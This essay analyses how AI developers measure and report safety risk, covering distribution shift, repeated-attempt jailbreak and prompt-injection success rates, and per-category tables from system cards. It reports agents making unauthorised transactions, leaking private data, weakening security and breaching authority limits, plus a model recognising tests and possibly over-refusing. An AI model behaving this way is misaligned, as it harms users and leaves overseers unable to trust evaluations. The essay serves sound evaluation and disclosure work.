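1 − (1 − r)ⁿ.

If a system fails on 0.1% of attempts, someone who makes 1,000 independent attempts has a 63% chance of causing at least one failure (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰). A customer who sends one ordinary request to the same system faces a 0.1% risk. Every worst case so far has measured the expected loss on a single input, which captures the customer's risk but not the risk from repeated attempts.

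Enlarging the ambiguity set is a poor way to account for deployment shifts. If the set includes every distribution over the tested prompts, the worst-case risk equals the failure rate on the single worst prompt. One prompt that always fails makes this risk 100%, whether an attacker would need a minute or a month to find it, so a useful measure has to include the attacker's effort.

OpenAI reported such a measure for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Automated attackers held conversations with the model and adapted to its answers. The model succeeds at a budget of n attempts only if it avoids unsafe assistance in all n, and OpenAI plotted the success rate against n. If ℓ₁, …, ℓ_n are the losses on the attempts, the corresponding failure rate estimates E[max(ℓ₁, …, ℓ_n)], the expected loss on the worst attempt. DRO instead takes the largest expected loss over a set of distributions, sup over Q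 of E_Q[ℓ]. With a budget of one, OpenAI's measure reduces to the ordinary failure rate against those attackers.

The whole curve matters because the success rate at one number of attempts is hard to extrapolate to others. OpenAI also had Gray Swan, a company that tests models against attacks, measure resistance to prompt injection, in which someone hides malicious instructions in material an agent reads. Within 15 attempts per scenario, the estimated attack success rate was 8.5% for GPT-6 Astra and 27.0% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. If every attempt on Astra had the same independent chance of success, that chance would be 0.59%, and the chance that at least one of 1,000 attempts succeeded would be 99.7%. If instead attacks always succeeded in 8.5% of the scenarios and never in the rest, the success rate would still be 8.5% after 1,000 attempts. Measuring the rate at several numbers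 of attempts helps to distinguish these cases.

A high rate of resistance per attempt may give limited protection against an attacker who keeps trying. In OpenAI's internal tests of prompt injection, the share of attacks that the model resisted rose from 96.23% to 99.79%. If attempts are independent, an attacker would have an even chance of success after about 18 tries at the first rate and about 330 at the second. That large improvement may be enough to stop someone who gives up early or whose account the company closes, but software can make 330 attempts quickly.

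Adversarial tests also differ from ambiguity sets in the direction of their error. The worst case over a set is an upper limit on the risk if the premises hold, while a test with particular attackers gives a lower limit on what the best attacker could achieve. OpenAI reduced one source of false reassurance by using attackers that it had kept out of the model's training and that differed considerably from those in it, but no finite group of attackers can represent every possible attacker.

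*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) describes a test that measures an attacker's effort in money. FAR.AI, a research organisation, tested four leading models under identical conditions and estimated how much an attacker would have to spend to get reliable help from them with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. The safeguards of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each broke for under $300, while those of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol held. A cost is easier than a number of attempts to compare with an attacker's resources, though it will fall as attack tools improve.

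### A different system

Both premises concern what goes into the system. In DRO notation, the distribution Q varies and the model θ stays fixed. But deployers also change the system by writing their own instructions for the model (the system prompt), connecting tools and adding filters. Gringras's scaffolding study showed that such choices can raise one model's safety scores and lower another's.

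OpenAI, for example, has a policy that tells an agent when to stop and ask for the user's approval. It tested models without and with the policy in simulated workplaces that had ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions. Users get the policy by default. The table shows how often unwanted outcomes occurred.

| Unwanted outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol, no policy | GPT-5.6 Sol, with policy | GPT-6 Astra, no policy | GPT-6 Astra, with policy |
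|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised transactions | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Disclosure of private data | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |
| Unauthorised messages to outsiders | 12.9% | 8.4% | 1.7% | 1.4% |
| Weakened security | 8.1% | 1.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| **Overall** | **18.8%** | **8.0%** | **3.4%** | **3.0%** |

Unauthorised transactions are the worst category for both models without the policy, and data disclosure is the worst with it, although for Astra the difference between the two categories could be due to chance. The policy removes more than half of the older model's unwanted outcomes but only about a tenth of the newer one's, so a deployer can't assume that a safeguard will have the same effect on different models. The tasks were unusually difficult, so none of these rates describe ordinary use.

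No ambiguity set over inputs contains the change from the second column to the first, because that change alters the loss on the same task. A developer could treat each configuration as a separate domain, such as "web tasks with the approval policy". This is sound in principle, but five domains with and without tools, with and without a filter, and in short and long conversations make 40 combinations. At 1,537 tests each, the number needed earlier for a 2-point margin, the developer would have to run 61,480 tests. It seems more realistic to test the few configurations that most customers use and state which ones they are.

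Longer conversations change both the system's behaviour and the unit in which risk should be measured. OpenAI simulates extended conversations about mental health and self-harm to find problems that emerge only after many exchanges, and it reports the share of the model's messages that are safe. Suppose 0.5% of these messages are unsafe. If failures were independent, a conversation with 50 of the model's messages would contain at least one unsafe message 22% of the time. If they all occurred in a few conversations, the figure would be much lower. A deployer responsible for vulnerable users needs the rate per conversation, which can't be calculated from the rate per message alone.

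The developer also changes the system. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on OpenAI's November system card, reports that the company found its new models less resistant to jailbreaks than earlier ones and adjusted what they refuse in response. GPT-6 Astra's results were less than three months old when that card came out. A domain risk vector is valid for only one version, so a customer whose product switches automatically to the next version no longer has a valid one.

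A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test, so the shift can depend on the model as well as its users. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator that tested GPT-6 Astra for OpenAI, found that the model expressed awareness of being tested in 41.1% of samples at one high reasoning setting. Partly for that reason, Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour in its tests were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment. Reweighting the test results cannot correct for this shift, because they contain only behaviour during tests.

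### Use that responds to published results

People can change their behavior after reading a safety report. Suppose the developer of the invented assistant publishes its five failure rates and every customer with web tasks leaves. The average failure rate falls from 1.38% to 1.0%, though the model has not improved. If people looking for a weakness instead raise the share of web tasks from 2% to 10%, with coding's share falling to match, the average rises to 2.95%.

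The assumption that the deployment mix q is independent of the published risks r fails here. A forecast of the average depends on that assumption, but the worst-domain bound doesn't, because it holds for every mix of the five domains, including one that people choose after reading r. In both cases above, the risk remains below 20%. The group set has this advantage over any ball centred on past use.

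The protection does not cover shifts within a domain. If readers use the report to find the most dangerous requests within web tasks, the conversations in that domain change, and the failure rate can exceed 20%. This strengthens the case for giving the narrowest results only to auditors, though honest deployers would then have less information.

Attackers can also choose between models. FAR.AI argues in the title of its leaderboard that frontier AI is only as safe as its weakest model. If one system costs under $300 to break and another withstands the test, a rational attacker will use the first. The leaderboard measures the cost of attacks, not whether attackers respond to its rankings, so the size of this effect is unknown. But a regulator would be wrong to average over models and assume that misuse will stay evenly spread among them.

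### Sets with more structure

Describing more carefully what can change would remove some of the faults of simple balls. Wasserstein balls can cover a new use that closely resembles a tested one, but only if the distance between prompts reflects how dangerous the prompts are.

Sets defined by a distance are less useful for changes in outcomes than for changes in inputs. The distance can cover outcomes too, with a fixed distance c for changing a safe outcome to an unsafe one. A ball of radius ρ then raises the worst-case risk by at least ρ/c, up to 100%, whatever the model. If ρ/c is 5 percentage points, a model that failed on 1% of tests gets a worst-case risk of at least 6%, and one that failed on 3% gets at least 8%. The extra five points come from the evaluator's assumption, so they don't show which model will perform better under a new guideline.

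Causally structured sets are more promising. *Evaluating Model Robustness and Stability to Dataset Shift* (2020) presents a method in which the user chooses a subpopulation size and lists which variables should keep the same distribution and which may change. The method then finds the subpopulation of that size with the worst average loss under the permitted changes. For the painkiller question, a clinic could keep the age distribution of its patients fixed and let the share with kidney disease at each age vary. If the result is bad, the paper suggests using the subpopulation as part of a "warning label" for users. The clinic's label could read "Do not use for patients with reduced kidney function", which is more helpful than a chi-squared radius.

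The size of the subpopulation is still difficult to choose. *Evaluating Robustness to Dataset Shift via Parametric Robustness Sets* (2022) gives a laboratory testing example in which the worst-case 20% corresponds to a hospital that always tests healthy patients and never tests sick ones. This can happen because the cap on shares, with α = 20%, allows any behaviour to become up to five times as common. If a hospital normally tests 30% of healthy patients and leaves 20% of sick patients untested, five times either figure is at least 100%, so the set includes a hospital that tests every healthy patient and no sick ones.

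The paper's alternative is to let a probability change only through a few chosen parameters. One possible parameter is a change in the log-odds of testing that is the same for healthy and sick patients, where the odds are p/(1 − p). Lowering the log-odds by 1 cuts the testing rate from 30% to 14% for healthy patients and from 80% to 60% for sick ones. A hospital with these rates tests less but still tests the sick more often, as any real hospital would. The method can change the patients' ages at the same time, and it needs data only from the original hospital.

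The drawback is that someone must know which variables matter and have recorded them. Medical researchers often have a good idea of what changes between hospitals. Developers of a general-purpose assistant have less information, but they could reasonably do this for health advice, where the important facts about a user are well known, without attempting it for every domain.

### Sampling and monitoring real use

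A random sample of actual conversations needs no ambiguity set, because it comes from the distribution of interest. It includes new uses, details that users leave out and the deployer's configuration. Its main limitation is that it describes only the deployment it came from. OpenAI replayed 54,218 past coding tasks from its own employees and found serious misbehaviour in 0.063% of them for GPT-6 Astra and 0.135% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI cautions that the result is a better guide to internal use than to external use, because the two distributions differ.

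Small samples from a new setting can still be valuable for adapting a model. Zeng and colleagues compared 22 methods, including five kinds of DRO, on 7,650 shifts between US states in three prediction tasks. Their own method describes each row of data in words, converts the words to numbers with a language model, and trains a small network on the result. They counted how often it performed best among shifts where the best method led by more than one percentage point.

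| Task | Best method, no adaptation | Best method, adapted with 32 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Income | 85% | 86% |
| Whether a person moved home | 78% | 86% |
| Public health insurance | 45% | 56% |

The adapted version used 32 labelled examples from the new state, which improved performance on health insurance by an average of 1.2 points over all 2,550 shifts and 5.4 points over the 500 worst. The 7,650 shifts reuse the same 51 places, so they provide far fewer than 7,650 independent pieces of evidence. Even so, a few examples from the distribution a model will face appear to be more useful than a worst case calculated from a different distribution.

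The same sample is far too small to establish safety. If none of 32 conversations fails, the true failure rate could still be 9%. A deployer could sensibly use the first few dozen conversations to correct a system and a few thousand later ones to measure its failure rate.

Monitoring extends the sample over time. *A unified framework for dataset shift diagnostics* (2022) presents DetectShift, a set of statistical tests that separately check for changes in the inputs, the outcomes, each given the other, and the two together. The results are on comparable scales, so an operator can tell which change is largest, and so whether to reweight the published vector of domain results or run new tests.

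Monitoring outcomes requires somebody to grade them. Suppose the clinic grades 200 random health conversations and raises an alarm if it finds eight or more failures. If the true failure rate is still 2%, this gives a false alarm about 5% of the time. If the rate has risen to 5%, the clinic misses the change about 21% of the time. More grading would improve these odds, but patients would already have received the bad advice. Monitoring is therefore a reasonable safeguard against frequent, minor failures but a weak one against a failure that must never happen. Adversarial tests before release are more useful against that kind of failure, because testers search for it directly instead of waiting for it to appear in a sample.

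### Stress tests and forecasts

Defenders of divergence balls can reply to these objections that a ball is meant as a stress test, not a forecast. On this view, its radius need not match any real deployment, as long as evaluators apply the same radius to every model. Engineers likewise test bridges with heavier loads than they expect from traffic, and bank supervisors calculate losses in recessions they don't expect.

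This is a good answer to the complaint that nobody knows the right radius. It also fits the satellite-image results of Li and colleagues, in which models with lower tail averages did better on later images. The poor results of robust training on tabular data don't contradict it, because a stress test can be informative about a model not trained to pass it.

But a stress test has to put stress on the parts that might break, and the most common kind of ball doesn't do this for safety tests. When each conversation scores 0 or 1, all failures are equally bad, so the worst distribution in a ball around individual conversations simply gives more weight to every failure. Its risk depends only on how many failures there were. For a chi-squared ball it is

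r̄ + √(ρ r̄(1 − r̄)),

until it reaches 100%. The invented assistant, with a failure rate of 20% on web tasks, gets 13.0% at a radius of 1. An assistant that fails 1.38% of the time in every domain gets 13.0% as well. For 0-or-1 scores, such a stress test can never rank a model with a lower average failure rate below one with a higher average, so it adds nothing to the comparison.

A ball over domains does distinguish the two. At a radius of 1, the invented assistant's worst case is 4.37%, while the uniform assistant's is still 1.38%. But the ranking can depend on the radius. A third assistant that fails 3% of the time in every domain is worse than the invented assistant at radii below about 0.29 and better above that. Evaluators who compare models this way should therefore publish the worst case at several radii. Calculating these requires the domain risk vector, so a developer that can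 do so can publish the vector too.

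## What safety reports publish now and what the guarantee would require

AI companies publish many safety results by category. Most of the categories are kinds of forbidden content, such as hate or extremism, and the companies often choose difficult test prompts. To calculate its own risk, a deployer needs the failure rate for each kind of use, measured on typical examples of that use.

### Rates by category on difficult cases

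OpenAI reports GPT-6 Astra's safe-completion rate in each category, meaning the share of test conversations in which neither the model's response nor its actions broke the company's safety policies. The conversations represent difficult cases from real use. OpenAI ran them without the classifiers and other safeguards that it uses with the model in its products.

OpenAI's card for an earlier model, GPT-5.5 Instant, has a similar table. Six of its categories show how much the split can matter.

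| Category | GPT-5.3 Instant | GPT-5.5 Instant |
|---|---|---|
| Violent crime | 92.5% | 93.4% |
| Nonviolent crime | 92.7% | 95.7% |
| Extremism | 100.0% | 94.3% |
| Hate | 90.4% | 82.7% |
| Self-harm | 88.4% | 87.8% |
| Gore | 86.7% | 70.3% |

The average of the six rates fell from 91.8% to 87.4%, which shows that the newer model did worse on this test overall but not how the changes differed by category. The measured failure rate on gore more than doubled, while the rate on nonviolent crime fell by about two fifths. A bank worried about fraud and a publisher of horror stories could therefore reasonably prefer different models. OpenAI cautions that the results can vary somewhat.

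Scores can vary widely by chance when a category has few prompts. In its system card for o3 and o4-mini, OpenAI gave o4-mini 0.93 on extremist propaganda, against 1 for the other two models in the table. A note explained that the category had only 30 prompts and that o4-mini had correctly refused 28 of them. With 2 failures in 30 tests, the true failure rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 21%, a range that readers couldn't have calculated from the score alone.

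Choosing difficult cases from one model's failures also biases the test against that model. Suppose two models each fail on 100 of the same 1,000 conversations, but only 10 of the failures are shared. A tester who keeps only the first model's 100 failures will measure a failure rate of 100% for the first model and 10% for the second, although both fail on 10% of the full set.

Something similar happened with OpenAI's fixed set of jailbreak prompts, which automated attackers wrote to defeat past GPT models. GPT-5.6 Sol resisted only 5.8% of the prompts in the "high risk" biology category, compared with 97.3% for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI says the low rates for older models are expected and do not represent real traffic. Comparisons within the GPT-6 family should be fairer. The table gives the share of attacks each model resisted. Sol and Luna are cheaper than Astra.

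| Category | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Sol | GPT-6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, high risk | 97.3% | 85.8% | 73.8% |
| Biology, severe | 98.2% | 81.3% | 73.0% |
| Violence, moderate | 94.7% | 89.5% | 77.0% |
| Violence, severe | 98.3% | 90.5% | 89.3% |
| Cybersecurity | 91.5% | 79.8% | 87.5% |

Sol's average is higher than Luna's (85.4% against 80.1%), but Luna resisted more of the cybersecurity attacks. The 95% intervals for that category do not overlap (Sol's ends at 83.5% and Luna's starts at 83.8%). Readers can see this only because OpenAI published the categories and the intervals. OpenAI notes that some of Luna's higher scores may come from refusing too much in general. The intervals are as wide as one would expect from about 400 prompts per category.

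A category name alone does not define a domain. In OpenAI's own biology test, GPT-6 Astra without safeguards responded safely to 99.8% of severe prompts and 97.0% of dual-use ones (those with both harmless and harmful applications). SecureBio, an outside evaluator, tested the model with safeguards and found it refused 82.9% of the requests SecureBio thought it should refuse. These results are compatible because SecureBio used its own list of requests and counted refusals. It also notes that responses short of a refusal vary in how much risk they carry. A reader who saw only "biology: 99.8%" would get a very different impression of the model from one who saw only "biology: 82.9%".

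### Pooled rates and changes without a baseline

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model, gives its main result for harmful requests as one rate that pools single prompts from 16 policy areas in seven languages. It has separate tables for some areas, including child safety and suicide, and splits its tests of longer conversations by risk area. It reports most results both for the programming interface (API) with no added instructions and for the Claude.ai app with its usual system prompt. Neither set of tests includes the further safeguards Anthropic applies in production.

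| Test of Claude Fable 5.1 | API | Claude.ai |
|---|---|---|
| Single harmful prompts, all 16 areas | 94.67% (±0.73) | 99.53% (±0.08) |
| Single prompts, child safety | 99.90% (±0.15) | 99.98% (±0.05) |
| Long conversations, child safety | 84% (±6) | 100% |
| Single prompts, suicide and self-harm | 99.30% (±0.34) | 100% |
| Long conversations, suicide and self-harm | 60% (±14) | 94% (±7) |

The single-prompt rows give the share of harmless responses, and the long-conversation rows give the share of conversations in which the model behaved appropriately throughout. Because these standards differ, the drop from 99.30% to 60% doesn't measure the effect of length alone. It still shows that a company building a counselling product on the API would be unwise to rely on the single-prompt result.

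The configuration tested can change which model looks safer. On single harmful prompts, Fable 5.1 did worse than Claude Opus 5 through the API (94.67% against 96.34%) but better on Claude.ai (99.53% against 98.54%). A developer buying API access would therefore need different results from a person using the app.

The API gap between Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 is 1.67 percentage points. Anthropic attributes most of it to illegal substances, with smaller contributions from disordered eating and targeted violence. If the 16 areas had equal numbers of prompts, illegal substances would have to be more than 13 points worse to account for most of the gap (0.5 × 1.67 × 16). That would be a large change for a drug-treatment charity, though less alarming than it sounds, because Anthropic grades this test conservatively. Many of the responses it marked as failures discouraged drug use but gave too much procedural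 detail.

The long-conversation results by risk area look more like a domain risk vector, but Anthropic warns against comparing them across areas because each area has its own grading rubric. The largest failure rate is therefore not a useful measure of worst-domain risk. Readers can still compare models or configurations within one area. For example, Anthropic reports that the model did worse than its predecessor on surveillance, biological weapons and violent extremism when tested through the API.

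Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026), a much shorter card, gives only changes from the previous model, Gemini 3.7 Flash. Violations of the text safety policies fell by 0.4 percentage points, but violations in the multilingual test rose by 5.4 points. Reporting the two results separately is useful because a pooled result could have hidden the regression. Without a baseline, a customer can't tell how serious the regression is. A rise from 1% to 6.4% would multiply the failures by more than six, while a rise from 40% to 45.4% would increase them by about an eighth. Google DeepMind calls the regression slight and says that its reviewers found the losses to be overwhelmingly false positives or not egregious.

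### From test scores to harm in use

These habits are also common in safety testing outside the companies. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* and found that 79% relied mainly or entirely on the rate of a yes-or-no outcome, such as whether an attack succeeded. Only 36 distinguished levels of severity, and 14 of those gave a principled reason for the levels. Just five addressed a class of neglected but well-documented problems that includes distribution shift and unequal harm to vulnerable groups.

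Yu and colleagues also object to calling a benchmark's failure rate a probability of harm. They prefer terms such as "observed frequency" and recommend combining the rate with an estimate of how often the tested situation occurs in real use. When they did this, systems with similar benchmark scores could differ about tenfold in estimated deployment risk.

For example, if two companies' chatbots each give an unsafe response to 5% of requests for help with fraud, they have the same benchmark score. But if such requests are ten times as common at one company, the unsafe responses are also ten times as common there.

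The same reasoning makes results by type of harmful request usable in the mixture formula. Let π_h be the share of a deployment's conversations that contain a harmful request of type h, and let f_h be the rate of unsafe responses to such requests. With π₀ and f₀ for conversations that contain no harmful request, and assuming that no conversation belongs to two types, the deployment's risk is

R = π₀f₀ + Σ π_h f_h.

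The term for ordinary conversations can easily be the largest. Suppose 1% of the clinic's conversations involve self-harm, and the assistant fails in 10% of those and gives dangerous advice in 2% of the rest. Self-harm then contributes 0.1 percentage points to the risk, and ordinary questions contribute 1.98. A test of only harmful requests would miss almost all of the clinic's risk.

OpenAI tests health advice separately, but it reports scores rather than failure rates. GPT-6 Astra scored 64.7 out of 100 on HealthBench Professional, which tests models on clinicians' uses and awards points for meeting a list of criteria. The score includes a length penalty of 1.47 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000. A hospital could sensibly use the score to compare two models, but not to work out how often either one gives dangerous advice.

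### Grades, guidance and law

AILuminate, a benchmark that the industry consortium MLCommons released in December 2024, converts failure rates into grades. It covers 12 hazard categories, including violent crime, hate, privacy and specialised advice. In each one, MLCommons compares the system's share of violating responses with that of a reference built from small, openly available models:

| Grade | Share of violating responses |
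|---|---|
| Excellent | Below 0.1% |
| Very Good | Less than half the reference rate |
| Good | From half to one and a half times the reference rate |
| Fair | From one and a half to three times the reference rate |
| Poor | More than three times the reference rate |

The overall grade applies the same scale to all the prompts together, so it can hide a bad category. Suppose the reference fails on 2% of prompts in every category, and a new system fails on 0.5% in eleven categories and 6.4% in the twelfth. With equal numbers of prompts in each category, the new system's overall failure rate is 0.99%, just under half the reference rate. Its grade is Very Good overall but Poor in the twelfth category. MLCommons also publishes the category grades, so readers can see the Poor one.

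The grades are still hard to use in a calculation. If the reference fails on 1% of hate prompts and 10% of specialised-advice prompts, "Good" means a failure rate between 0.5% and 1.5% for hate and between 5% and 15% for specialised advice. A deployer that wants to weight the categories by its own use needs the underlying rates.

Government guidance is less specific. In its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework of January 2023, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) asks developers to measure performance in conditions similar to those of deployment and to document how far the results generalise. It says accuracy measurements "may include" separate results for different segments of the data.

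The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is also voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they meet binding duties under the EU AI Act. Those duties began to apply in August 2025, and the Act let the European Commission enforce them from August 2026. Anthropic lists the code among the rules its compliance framework covers. The code's safety chapter applies only to the most advanced models and focuses on four large-scale dangers: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Companies send their full reports to the EU's AI Office and publish summaries only where necessary. The AI Office may therefore receive detailed results on weapons, but the code does little for a clinic that wants to know how a model handles drug doses.

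Article 13 of the AI Act comes closest to requiring results by group. It requires providers of high-risk systems to state the accuracy users can expect and, "when appropriate", how the system performs for the specific people or groups it is meant for. A general-purpose assistant is not automatically high-risk, but a product built on one to screen job applicants would be. The article covers groups of people rather than kinds of task, so it is more likely to reveal a difference between older and younger applicants than one between coding and web tasks. The requirements for most high-risk systems were originally due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as recruitment.

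### What is missing

The table compares the three companies' cards with what a deployer would need to apply the mixture bound.

| What a deployer needs | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.1 | Gemini 3.8 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate domains | Mostly categories of forbidden content, with some tests of agents and health | Main result pooled; some policy areas and kinds of agent separate | Results by input type and for multiple languages |
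| Typical examples of each domain | Mostly difficult cases | Test prompts and simulated users | Automated tests of safety policies |
| Intervals | On the fixed jailbreak tests | On the main tables | None in the table of results |
| Severity | Separate levels for biology and violence | Mostly in the written discussion | A general statement from manual review |
| Configuration | Model alone in many tests, with safeguards in others | API and Claude.ai side by side | One change per test |

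None of the failure rates described above is published with the share of real use it applies to. A deployer can supply its own shares if it can match its use to the listed categories. This is fairly easy for prompt injection, where Anthropic has separate sections for coding, computer use and browser use, but much harder for a tutoring company when the categories are hate, gore and extremism.

The lack of typical examples seems to be the most serious gap, because a deployer can't correct for it with arithmetic. If the clinic multiplied its share of self-harm conversations by the 40% failure rate from Anthropic's long conversations, the result would almost certainly be too high, because Anthropic's simulated users follow instructions from policy experts and often try to steer the model towards harm, which most patients don't do. Nobody could estimate the size of the error without a sample of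 real conversations.

Even a careful description of the configuration may leave out something that matters. OpenAI gave its dots agents a series of related jobs in which the limits of their authority kept changing. The share of runs with a moderate breach of those limits rose from 8.6% to 19.7% when the number of jobs between the first and the last went from five to ten. An office reading a report that listed only "dots, default settings" could not tell which rate to expect.

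### A specimen report

The developer of the invented assistant could fit most of the missing information on one page. In this example, a failure is severe if it could plausibly cause serious injury or a loss of more than $10,000. All the figures are invented.

| Domain | Share of all use | Tests | Failures | Failure rate (95% interval) | Severe failures | Your share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
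| Coding | 50% | 1,500 | 6 | 0.4% (0.2–0.9) | 0 | |
| Writing | 30% | 1,500 | 9 | 0.6% (0.3–1.1) | 1 | |
| Health advice | 12% | 1,500 | 30 | 2.0% (1.4–2.8) | 12 | |
| Chat in low-resource languages | 6% | 1,500 | 90 | 6.0% (4.9–7.3) | 9 | |
| Web tasks as an agent | 2% | 1,500 | 300 | 20.0% (18.1–22.1) | 45 | |
| Any other use | 0% | 0 | | Unknown | | |
| **Average, weighted by all use** | **100%** | **7,500** | | **1.38% (±0.23)** | | |

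The developer would print notes under the table, such as these:

- Web tasks are jobs in which the assistant clicks or types on a website. A conversation in a low-resource language counts there, whatever its subject, unless it is a web task.
- Testers drew the conversations in each domain at random from the past three months of use and removed personal details. They ran the web tasks on copies of real websites.
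- The results apply only to the named version of the model with its default instructions. Web tasks used the policy that requires the user's approval for purchases and messages.
- Two people graded every response without knowing which version had produced it. The intervals cover sampling error but not mistakes in grading.
- The tests did not cover legal advice, conversations of more than 50 messages or deliberate attacks. A separate table reports attacks by number of attempts.

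The last column is for the deployer. With shares q_d, failure rates r_d and n_d tests in each domain, its estimated risk is Σ q_d r_d, and an approximate 95% margin is

1.96 × √( Σ q_d² r_d(1 − r_d) / n_d ).

For the browser-agent firm, with 90% web tasks and 10% coding, this gives an overall rate of 18.0% ± 1.8 points and a severe-failure rate of 2.7%. For the clinic, with 90% health advice and 10% low-resource languages, it gives an overall rate of 2.4% ± 0.65 points and a severe-failure rate of 0.78%. The firm's overall rate is about seven and a half times the clinic's, but its severe-failure rate is only about three and a half times as high.

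The zero for severe coding failures still allows a true rate of about 0.2%, or 2,000 severe failures in a million coding conversations.

The specimen cannot guarantee that conversations in a domain will be the same in a given deployment as in the test. The health conversations come from all the developer's customers, and the clinic's patients may be older or sicker. The notes at least show the clinic where the test conversations came from, so it can test a few hundred of its own before relying on the 2% figure.

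### Objections to publishing this much

Grading would be a modest expense for a large developer. If two graders each spend ten minutes on every response, the specimen requires 2,500 hours of skilled work. By comparison, OpenAI estimates that one part of its automated search for jailbreaks in GPT-6 Astra used the equivalent of 200,000 hours on an A100, a widely used AI chip, counting only the model under test. Grading might be too expensive for a start-up, which could reasonably test fewer domains and leave the others marked "unknown".

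Companies could publish some results with almost no extra work, because they have already run the tests. Anthropic could publish its single-prompt results for each of the 16 policy areas. If the areas have equal numbers of prompts and similar failure rates, the margin of error for Fable 5.1 on the API would grow about fourfold, from ±0.73 points to about ±3. Separate results for the seven languages would have margins of about ±2. Splitting by both policy area and language would produce 112 cells with margins of nearly ±8 points, which is probably too imprecise to be worth publishing.

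Companies may also want to keep their customers' habits secret. A competitor could learn from the shares of use in the specimen that the assistant's agent business is still small, and a supplier with one dominant customer might reveal that customer's activity by publishing its shares. But a deployer doesn't need the second column, because the deployer fills in the last one. The developer could give the true shares to a regulator in confidence and publish an average clearly labelled as equally weighted, which would be 5.8% in the specimen. Usage figures are evidently not always too sensitive to publish, since Anthropic regularly publishes them in its Economic Index, though in categories that don't match its safety tests.

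The danger of helping attackers is harder to dismiss. But secrecy probably harms honest deployers more than it hinders skilled attackers, because attackers can probe a public model themselves, while a clinic or a small firm usually lacks the time and expertise. A failure rate is also much less useful to an attacker than a working method. OpenAI already makes a similar distinction by publishing jailbreak results for biology and cybersecurity while keeping details that might help attackers in an internal safeguards report. For weapons, where one success could be catastrophic, a developer could disclose less, publishing only whether the model's failure rate stayed within a stated limit and making the figures available to auditors.

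The last objection is that a neat table would make the numbers look more certain than they are. The intervals in the specimen cover only sampling error. They don't cover mistakes or disagreements about what counts as unsafe, like the one that separates 99.8% from 82.9% in biology. On September 22, 2026, nineteen days after publishing its card, OpenAI revised GPT-6 Astra's health scores because it had misconfigured the evaluation. But a pooled average contains the same errors and makes them harder to find. An outsider who sees only the pooled 1.38% wouldn't know which test to repeat, but could check a report of 300 failures in 1,500 web tasks if it defined failure and described the websites.
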